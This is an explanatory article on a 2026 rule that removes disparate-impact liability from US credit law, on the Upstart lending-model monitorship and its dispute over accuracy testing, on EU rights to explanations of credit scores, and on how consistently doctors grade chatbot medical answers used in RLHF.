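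The second step is largely about validity. The third can make a valid reason impermissible, because a factor that really does predict repayment may have to go if another would do the same work with less harm. Experts can disagree about how large a disparity has to be, and about how much accuracy a lender can lose before the alternative no longer works "as well". (The lender Upstart and its outside monitor failed to agree on questions of this kind.)

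### How to recognise a proxy

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the college they attended. There are two colleges, North and South, and two groups of applicants, X and Y. Members of group X make up 90% of North's graduates and 10% of South's.

| Share who default | X, North | X, South | Y, North | Y, South | All North | All South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College matters in both groups | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
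| College stands in for the group | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

*Invented default rates for graduates of two colleges.*

The overall figures are almost the same in both rows, and a scoring model would learn to favour North in either case. But in the second row, knowing the college doesn't help predict default once we know the group, so college is a proxy for group. A lender can tell the two situations apart only by comparing graduates within each group.

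This comparison requires data on race, which the law generally bars lenders from collecting for loans other than mortgages. They can instead estimate an applicant's race from a name and address. Lenders call this "proxy analysis" too, although its purpose is to check for discrimination.

Most real variables fall between the two rows. A college may affect its graduates' earnings and also reflect where they grew up and what their parents could afford. Someone has to decide how much of a variable's predictive power must come from the group before it counts as a proxy. This decision mattered less under the effects test, because a lender might have had to replace the variable even if it was not a proxy.

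### Why the CFPB removed the effects test

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now provides that the effects test does not apply under the Act. The commentary still prohibits neutral criteria, but only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and somebody designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of those characteristics.

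The rule also restricts special credit programmes, which help people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for them.

The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The employment statute in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases describe results, whereas ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed characteristic. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits its purpose. The CFPB concludes that ECOA fails the first condition. It adds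 that the 1977 rule relied solely on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report that left courts "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices.

The CFPB also argues that the effects test encourages lenders to do what the Act forbids, because a lender that fears liability will examine its results by race and may adjust its policies until those results look balanced. The CFPB thinks this could also violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact under other laws, and that approving one applicant for credit, unlike admitting one to a university, does not mean refusing another.

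The two sides have different practices in mind. A lender that picks whichever of two race-blind formulas produces the smaller disparity still scores every applicant by the same formula. The ban on disparate treatment already covers the other practice, adding points for members of a group, which scores applicants by different rules. The CFPB's argument is therefore weaker against searching for less discriminatory alternatives than against adjusting individual scores, although the search requires the lender to look at race when choosing a formula.

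The CFPB also suggests that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would widen access to credit. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objects that the agency gave no concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent.

### The objections to its reading of the Act

Another part of the 2015 housing decision is the hardest for the CFPB to explain. The Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans forbids discrimination "because of race" and, like ECOA, contains no phrase about results, but the Supreme Court held that the section covers disparate impact.

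The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this holding, and that the section, unlike ECOA, exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, since an appraiser who considers a neighbourhood's schools is not acting because of race. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for age, excuse only the open use of a prohibited basis. The difference is real, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed the section.

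Opponents also pointed to the phrase "on the basis of", which the Court had used in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact three years before Congress passed ECOA. The CFPB found that the Court had used it interchangeably with "because of", and concluded that neither phrase refers to effects.

Opponents also objected that the Act bases punitive damages partly on how far a lender's violation was intentional, which they took to mean that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB replied that this provision may distinguish degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate harm. A lender can also break the Act's procedural rules by accident, for example by forgetting to send a notice, so the provision would make sense even without disparate impact.

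The history favours the opponents more clearly. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had held that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two more had assumed it without deciding. Congress amended the Act several times without removing the test, and according to one commenter, it rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The CFPB considers this weak evidence because none of those courts analysed the wording closely and Congress may have had other reasons for not removing the test.

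Many opponents argued that intent is hard to prove when an automated lending model has selected its own variables from thousands of candidates. The CFPB responded that the ban on intentional proxies remains and that any gap is "a choice of Congress".

Most of the 64,502 comments examined in NFHA (2026), an analysis by the National Fair Housing Alliance, opposed the proposal. The CFPB adopted it unchanged, explaining that "policy cannot override the law". Neither the commenters nor the agency can settle what the statute means. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must decide the best reading of a statute for themselves, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading.

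### The lawsuits and the laws that still apply

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued first, in the federal court in Washington. The National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposes the change, summarises the complaint in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that 32 days was too short for comments, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

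On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is the announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. The plaintiffs challenge the removal of disparate impact and the changes to the rules on special credit programmes and on discouraging people from applying. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December.

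In the meantime, the rule "effectively eliminates" disparate impact as a ground for liability under ECOA, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Applicants can still bring such a claim, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

The Fair Housing Act offers a better option for loans connected with housing, including mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Act still binds lower courts. The Department of Housing and Urban Development restated the decision's three steps in a rule, HUD (2023), but in January 2026 it proposed to delete its regulations on the subject. The deletion would not overturn the decision, though judges and lenders would lose a detailed guide to applying it. The Act also protects fewer characteristics than ECOA, omitting age and marital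 status, so a mortgage formula that burdens older applicants, without any intent by the lender, could not be challenged under the Act's effects test.

Applicants for car loans, credit cards and personal loans depend largely on state law. According to the NCLC article, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. In September, 14 state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

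State rules face challenges as well. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025. The association's lawyers call them the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). A national lender may therefore have to keep testing for disparate impact in some states and for some loans, and may find it simpler to test everywhere.

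### One variable under the old and new rules

A lender may consider which college an applicant attended, because it is not a prohibited basis. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on why the lender chose that factor, what it predicts and what alternatives are available.

| How the lender uses college | ECOA before 21 July 2026 | ECOA since then, as the CFPB reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in order to exclude Black applicants | Unlawful | Unlawful |
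| Stands in for race, but nobody intended this | Open to challenge | Lawful |
| Predicts default within each group, but an equally good model has a smaller disparity | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Predicts default within each group, and no such model exists | Lawful | Lawful |

*The table assumes that scoring by college burdens Black applicants disproportionately.*

In the second situation, a lender could have defended itself under the old rule by showing that college predicted default in its overall figures. Its critics would have answered that this accuracy came entirely from race, which the lender may not score. The old commentary did not settle which side should win.

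In the third, suppose the lender's model approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and 5% of the approved borrowers default. Another model uses the applicant's degree subject and current income instead of college. It approves 68% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, with the same 5% default rate. Under the old rule, the lender would have had to switch unless it could show that the second model served its needs less well. Under the new rule, it can ignore the second model, even if its own staff built it.

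The new rule makes evidence of intent much more important. A lender that deducted points from applicants who attended a historically Black college would struggle to give an innocent explanation, because the variable is so closely tied to race. Intent would be harder to prove if a model had assigned low values to hundreds of colleges, some of which happened to have many Black students.

The hardest case is a lender that keeps college as a factor because it is profitable, even though its own expert warns that it is a proxy. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that a decision-maker acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same standard here, the warning alone would not make the lender liable, but it would help a plaintiff argue that profit was a pretext. Lenders therefore have some reason not to ask whether a factor is a proxy,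 or at least not to record the answer.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The NCLC article lists refusal notices among the parts of Regulation B that the CFPB did not change. A lender that refuses a completed application must normally, within 30 days of receiving it, either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

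The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. The official commentary gives the example "age of automobile". A lender that scored an applicant's college would have to disclose it whenever it was a principal reason for a refusal, and could not substitute a more conventional reason such as "insufficient income". This disclosure duty does not require the lender to show that the reasons are valid.

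The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. It also allows different methods of choosing them. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

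| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 38 | 34 |
| Credit history | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| College | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| Total | 52 | 76 | 73 |

*Invented points from a scoring system with a pass mark of 75.*

Comparing an applicant with people who just passed gives shortfalls of 10 points for credit history, 8 for income and 6 for college. Comparing the same applicant with all applicants, under the same model, gives 11 for college, 6 for credit history and 4 for income. A lender that reports two reasons would therefore list college first under the second method and omit it under the first. A machine-learning model may not have separate points for each factor, in which case the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, and Friedrich and colleagues found that explanation methods often contradict one another.

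In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that they may not just tick the nearest item on the sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop should identify the kind of business instead of writing "purchasing history". The circulars only interpret the regulation. If the CFPB withdrew them, lenders would lose its explanation of how specific to be, but the Act and the regulation would still require specific reasons.

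An applicant also cannot detect disparate impact from a notice. A notice that lists "college attended" doesn't show how that factor affected other people. Similarly, radiologists who check one diagnosis at a time could miss errors concentrated among Black patients.

### What European law requires lenders to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted a broader right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In C-634/21, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

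The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it. The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and it requires safeguards. Under American law, by contrast, the lender must give reasons for a refusal, even if it bought the score.

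The second case, C-203/22, settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

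Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the explanation would expose trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that raises this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets in advance.

The American applicant in the example might therefore read only "college attended", while a European applicant could learn how the college lowered the score and whether a different one would have changed the result. This gives the European applicant more to contest. But an agency that follows the Court's suggestion still has to choose which changes to describe, since either a different college or a higher income might have reversed the refusal.

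Neither ruling decides which factors a score may use, though other provisions address part of that question. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, and the EU AI Act adds separate duties for credit-scoring systems. An accurate explanation can still conceal a proxy. If college only stands in for ethnic group, a lender could correctly tell a graduate of South that a degree from North would have raised their score, but the graduate would not learn why the degree matters.

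## Upstart: a lender and its monitor fail to agree

Upstart, an American company whose software scores applicants for consumer loans, based its scores partly on the college an applicant had attended. Two advocacy groups objected in 2020, and the company agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model. Relman Colfax published four reports under the title *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*: a history of the dispute (April 2021), its methods and first results (November 2021), a search for a fairer model (September 2022) and a final report (March 2024). Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the most important one, on how to decide whether a fairer model is accurate enough.

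### The objection to scoring colleges

Upstart opened its lending platform in 2014. It hoped to find reliable borrowers among people with short credit histories by adding facts about education and work to the usual credit data. Banks and investors funded the loans.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), which advocates for people with student debt, published an experiment. The group requested quotes on Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans, changing the college but not the job, income or savings. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution, would have paid $1,724 more.

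Upstart replied that SBPC had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one person's credit report. It said changes to that report and to the model explained about half of the price differences. SBPC denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that period. Even on Upstart's account, about half of the price differences were unexplained, and SBPC had deliberately changed only the college.

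Upstart then explained, in answers to senators' questions, how its model used an applicant's college. It sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by the average entrance-test scores of their incoming students, and gave the model the tier. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. In July 2020 SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, wrote to Upstart that this caused an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers. They challenged the validity of the reason as well as its permissibility, arguing that test scores differ by race for reasons unrelated to academic merit and barely predict how students later perform.

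### What Upstart changed

Before any monitoring began, Upstart dropped the test scores from the variable and grouped colleges by how much their graduates earned. It also adjusted these earnings for minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority.

Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, which is also 10% above average. The two groups are then equal on average, although differences within each group remain.

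The adjustment ignores a difference in income that may well predict repayment, so it makes sense mainly as a response to the fairness objection. Upstart said it covered more than 400 colleges. It left out many that federal law would include, because a college can qualify as Hispanic-serving once a quarter of its students are Hispanic. Relman Colfax tested the model only with these changes in place, so its reports do not show whether the changes helped Black applicants.

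### The terms of the monitorship

Upstart and the two groups, SBPC and LDF, signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations and to pay up to $1.75 million for its work, whatever it concluded. The groups promised not to sue Upstart over its lending platform while the agreement lasted. The monitor had final control over the content of its reports, but it could not publish Upstart's results on particular tests. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue over discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt it.

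The agreement defined recommendations as less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but it did not specify how to tell whether an alternative did so.

### The tests for proxies

Relman Colfax looked for proxies by trying to predict borrowers' race, national origin, sex and age from the model's input variables. For race, it had to rely on estimates. For sex and age it published F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members who are correctly identified with the share of identifications that are correct. Guessing sex from the overall proportions scored 0.65, and the best prediction from Upstart's variables scored 0.75, a gain the monitor considered small. The corresponding scores for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older were 0.06 and 0.56.

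Some variables therefore revealed who was elderly, but they could also have predicted repayment for other reasons. To check, the monitor trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 or over, each time with and without these variables. Leaving them out reduced accuracy slightly even within an age group, so the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for being elderly. A graduation year can still distinguish a 30-year-old from a 50-year-old, but Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use that difference.

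Relman Colfax, the monitor, found no single input that was a meaningful predictor of race or national origin. However, a machine-learning model combines its inputs, and a combination can reveal race even if no single input does. The monitor could not test these combinations and did not rule out proxies. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes a firmer account of the result from Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, who welcomed the monitor having "confirmed" the absence of variables that implicate race, national origin, sex or age.

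### The adverse impact ratio

A model without proxies can still burden one group more than another. The monitor measured this with the adverse impact ratio, which is the model's approval rate for a protected group divided by its approval rate for a comparison group. A lender that approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants has a ratio of 0.71. If it switches to a model that approves 60% and 68%, the ratio rises to 0.88.

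As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a disparity that deserves attention. Relman Colfax chose 0.90 because a developer can change an automated credit model and predict the effect far more easily than an employer can change a hiring test. A ratio of 0.88 would prompt a search for a fairer model under the monitor's threshold but not under the regulators'. The monitor did not adjust the ratio for credit history or other accepted factors, because doing so would assume that nothing fairer could replace those factors.

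A threshold also prevents small losses from blocking large gains. Relman Colfax imagines an alternative model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against lowering any group's ratio would reject this model, but the monitor could accept it because the ratio for women stays above 0.90.

In the data the monitor reported for 2021 and early 2022, only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the public reports do not give that ratio. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in interest rates, but these were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

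Hoopes objects in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) that the ratio depends on who applies. Suppose two lenders each approve 70% of white applicants. One approves 60 of its 100 Black applicants, and the other approves 150 of 300. The second lender has the worse ratio, 0.71 against 0.86, but lends to more than twice as many Black borrowers. Upstart says its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional one. Relman Colfax had pointed out in 2021 that a model can approve more people in every group and still widen the gap between groups. The monitor treated a low ratio only as a reason to look for alternatives, not as proof of a violation.

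### The search for a fairer model

Relman Colfax and its consultants used an optimisation program that repeatedly dropped different combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it. They used estimated race to compare the resulting models, but none of these used it to score applicants. They would not recommend a model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsened a ratio already below that level. Relman Colfax describes two candidate models in detail.

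| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

*The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right.*

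With either model, more applicants would have taken loans, so Upstart would have earned more in fees. Its banks and investors would have expected less profit, but the assumption behind the profit estimates favours the existing model, which in fact predicted too many defaults.

Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did at every level of risk, so its extra error probably came mostly from mispredicting which borrowers would repay early. Investors lose the remaining interest when borrowers repay early, but these errors are no reason to worry that a fairer model would lend to people who cannot repay.

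Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate. But Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended a method for judging alternatives at future updates. The parties could not agree on this method.

### Two tests of comparable accuracy

Both sides measured accuracy by dividing records of past loans into equal parts, called folds. They trained the model on all the folds but one, measured its error on the remaining fold, and repeated this for each fold. Upstart's error measure covers both default and early repayment, but its formula is confidential.

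The monitor asked whether the alternative's average error fell within the existing model's uncertainty interval, which is that model's average error plus or minus one standard error. If someone repeated the measurement on new folds of similar loans, the existing model's average would fall in this interval about 68% of the time. For Upstart's model, the interval was plus or minus 10 points.

Upstart compared the two models on the same folds, subtracting one model's error from the other's on each fold. It then tested whether the average difference was distinguishable from zero, given how much the differences varied.

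| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 470 | 485 | 500 | 515 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative | 474 | 491 | 505 | 519 | 536 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

*Invented prediction errors for two models.*

The existing model's errors have a standard deviation of 23.7. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 10.6, so the monitor's interval runs from 489.4 to 510.6. The alternative averages 505, which is inside that interval, so it passes.

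The differences average 5 and have a standard deviation of only 1, which gives a standard error of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 3.8 to 6.2, excludes zero, so the alternative is measurably worse and fails Upstart's test.

The results conflict because some folds contain loans that are hard for any model to predict. Both models do badly on fold 5 and well on fold 1. This shared variation makes the existing model's average uncertain, but it cancels out when Upstart subtracts one model's error from the other's:

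variance of the difference = variance of one model + variance of the other − 2 × their covariance

Here the variance of the difference is 562.5 + 578.5 − 2 × 570 = 1. The monitor leaves out the covariance because it tests whether the existing model could easily have performed as badly as the alternative, while Upstart tests whether the alternative is worse on the same loans.

### How large a loss should count

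The monitor's best argument is that Upstart deploys its model knowing that the error may turn out 10 points higher than average, so it must consider that performance good enough. At the time, Regulation B required a lender to switch if its needs could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a fairer method, which need not mean identically. Relman Colfax also warns that a strict standard would turn testing into "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so fairer alternatives usually score a little worse, and a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely adopt one.

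The monitor also tested whether small differences last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of the data. This evidence is useful, but it comes from only one trial, and the monitor had used later data, including the test loans, to choose which variables to drop.

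Upstart's best argument is that accepting a risk of bad luck is different from accepting a known loss. A commuter whose train takes anywhere from 30 to 50 minutes still has a reason to avoid a route that always takes five minutes longer. The monitor's interval also depends on the amount of testing. With 15 folds instead of five, it would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, though Upstart's investors would have had the same needs. Upstart depends on money from those investors and its partner banks, who could take it elsewhere if its predictions got worse. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had shown no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of default, although Model 2 appeared to predict default equally well.

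Upstart's method is the better way to measure how much accuracy an alternative loses, but it cannot show whether the loss matters. With enough loans, it would detect a loss as small as a hundredth of a point. Upstart usually does not update its model for an improvement of less than one point, because the update would cost more than it was worth.

The two sides could have combined their ideas by agreeing in advance on the largest acceptable loss and then using Upstart's method to check whether an alternative exceeded it. The invented alternative, with a loss between 3.8 and 6.2 points, would pass if the limit was 8 and fail if it was 3. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders already set fixed limits, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy. Upstart and the monitor would still have had to agree on the limit. That choice depends partly on how much a lender should have to give up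 to reduce a disparity, which more testing cannot settle.

### What the monitorship achieved

Upstart gave the monitor access to data and a working model that lenders normally keep secret. It adopted the threshold of 0.90, the monitor's approach to finding proxies, and stricter limits on how far back variables such as graduation year can distinguish applicants. It also improved its testing for disparities before each model update. The reports describe these methods in enough detail for other companies to use them, and Relman Colfax knows of some that have.

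Upstart followed the threshold only in part. It developed a new way to find fairer models using adversarial debiasing, which trains one model to reduce the disparities that a second model detects. It planned to use this method when the ratio fell below 0.80 or when the model overestimated a group's risk of default. For most cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to rely on older methods, citing cost. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the new method, if it worked, whenever the ratio was below 0.90. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

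Unlike the task force on kidney tests, which reached agreement and kept its members' discussions confidential, Upstart and its monitor published the exact step on which they disagreed, so other lenders and regulators can continue the argument from there. Readers still cannot judge the proposed trade-off, because the reports give Model 2's loss of accuracy but not the improvement in its adverse impact ratio. The reports also don't isolate the effect of using colleges, the practice that started the dispute.

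### After the 2026 change of rule

Under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, Upstart could reject even an alternative that passed both tests. The CFPB had stopped enforcing the old standard before the rule took effect in July. Venable notes that the CFPB told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

The monitor, Upstart and the two groups had jointly asked regulators for guidance on when an alternative is accurate enough. They are unlikely to get it from the current administration, because an April 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement (NCLC, 2026).

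The question remains open under state laws that still recognise disparate impact. It could also return at the federal level through the lawsuit that Rouzer announced in October, in which LDF represents the plaintiffs. If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again need to know how much accuracy they may protect. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision that had settled this in a comparable case.

The new rule may also threaten the remedies that Upstart preferred. During the talks, Upstart proposed a special credit programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract (a small geographical area). The monitor and the two groups declined to collaborate on it or endorse it. Under the new limits on such programmes, one based on census tracts might be challenged as using an intentional proxy, since Relman Colfax gives small-area geography as a common example of a proxy for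 race. The adjustment for minority-serving colleges might be challenged too, because Upstart selects those colleges by the race of their students to improve their scores.

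## Doctors grading chatbot answers

Upstart and its monitor could check their models against records of who had repaid their loans. Nobody keeps a comparable record for a chatbot's medical advice, so developers ask doctors to grade the answers and treat the grades as the standard. Two studies from 2026 examine how much the doctors agree. In one, three psychiatrists applied visibly different standards. In the other, 186 physicians were about equally strict overall but contradicted one another in more than a fifth of cases.

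### From grades to training

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank or rate several answers, and the developers combine their judgments into scores. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the combined score for any answer. The developers adjust the chatbot so its answers get higher predicted scores. Since the reward model learns from the scores alone, it can pick up a shortcut, such as length, that happened to go with good answers.

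Written criteria make the reasons explicit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula for a reward based on a list of criteria, known as a rubric:

reward = Σ w · s

where s is the answer's score on one criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and the sum runs over all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for messages about suicidal thoughts gives 5 points for naming a crisis line, 3 for warmth and 1 for stating that the answer comes from an AI. A warm answer that names a crisis line gets 8, and a cooler one that names the line and mentions the AI gets 6. If the last criterion were worth 4 points, the cooler answer would win by 9 to 8. Experts can therefore disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, or about how much the criterion should count.

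In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote the criteria instead of doctors. It used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

Companies also use experts' grades to test finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated the safety of the model's answers. The clinicians who rated answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Raters agree more often by chance when most answers are desirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the answers were undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if only a fifth were.

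### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, heavy drinking and ADHD. Each model gave 90 answers. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 answers on eight factors without knowing which model had written them.

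| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
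| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

*Agreement among psychiatrists A, B and C. Scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so under the rubric a 5 for harm means no foreseeable harm.*

These ICCs measure the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores and count differences in strictness as disagreement. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56. Most answers scored well on harm, and this similarity may explain some of the low values.

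The doctors agreed least on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although their figure for hallucinations is very slightly higher than that for suicidal thoughts. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The differences between subjects were modest, however, and agreement on ADHD was not good either.

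Alpha can be negative, as it is for boundaries (−0.203), just because one psychiatrist is stricter than the others. Suppose psychiatrists A and B gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2. For each answer, two of the three possible pairs of psychiatrists would differ, or 67%. If we drew pairs of scores at random from all the answers, 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% would differ. Alpha would then be 1 − 0.67/0.44, or −0.5. Jafari and colleagues take their negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, regardless of how the others scored them.

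### How three outlooks grade one answer

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed that advice that suits one cultural community can be wrong for another, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly.

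One message in the study came from a user whose drinking was affecting his work and whose wife wanted him to cut back. A kind answer might suggest keeping a record of drinks and seeing a doctor, but never mention that it comes from an AI. A would probably pass it, because A told the interviewer that an answer sets appropriate boundaries if it doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help. B would credit its warmth and practical advice. C would mark it down, because C gave high scores for boundaries only when the answer reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. In the actual scores for boundaries, C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers to which A gave a 4.

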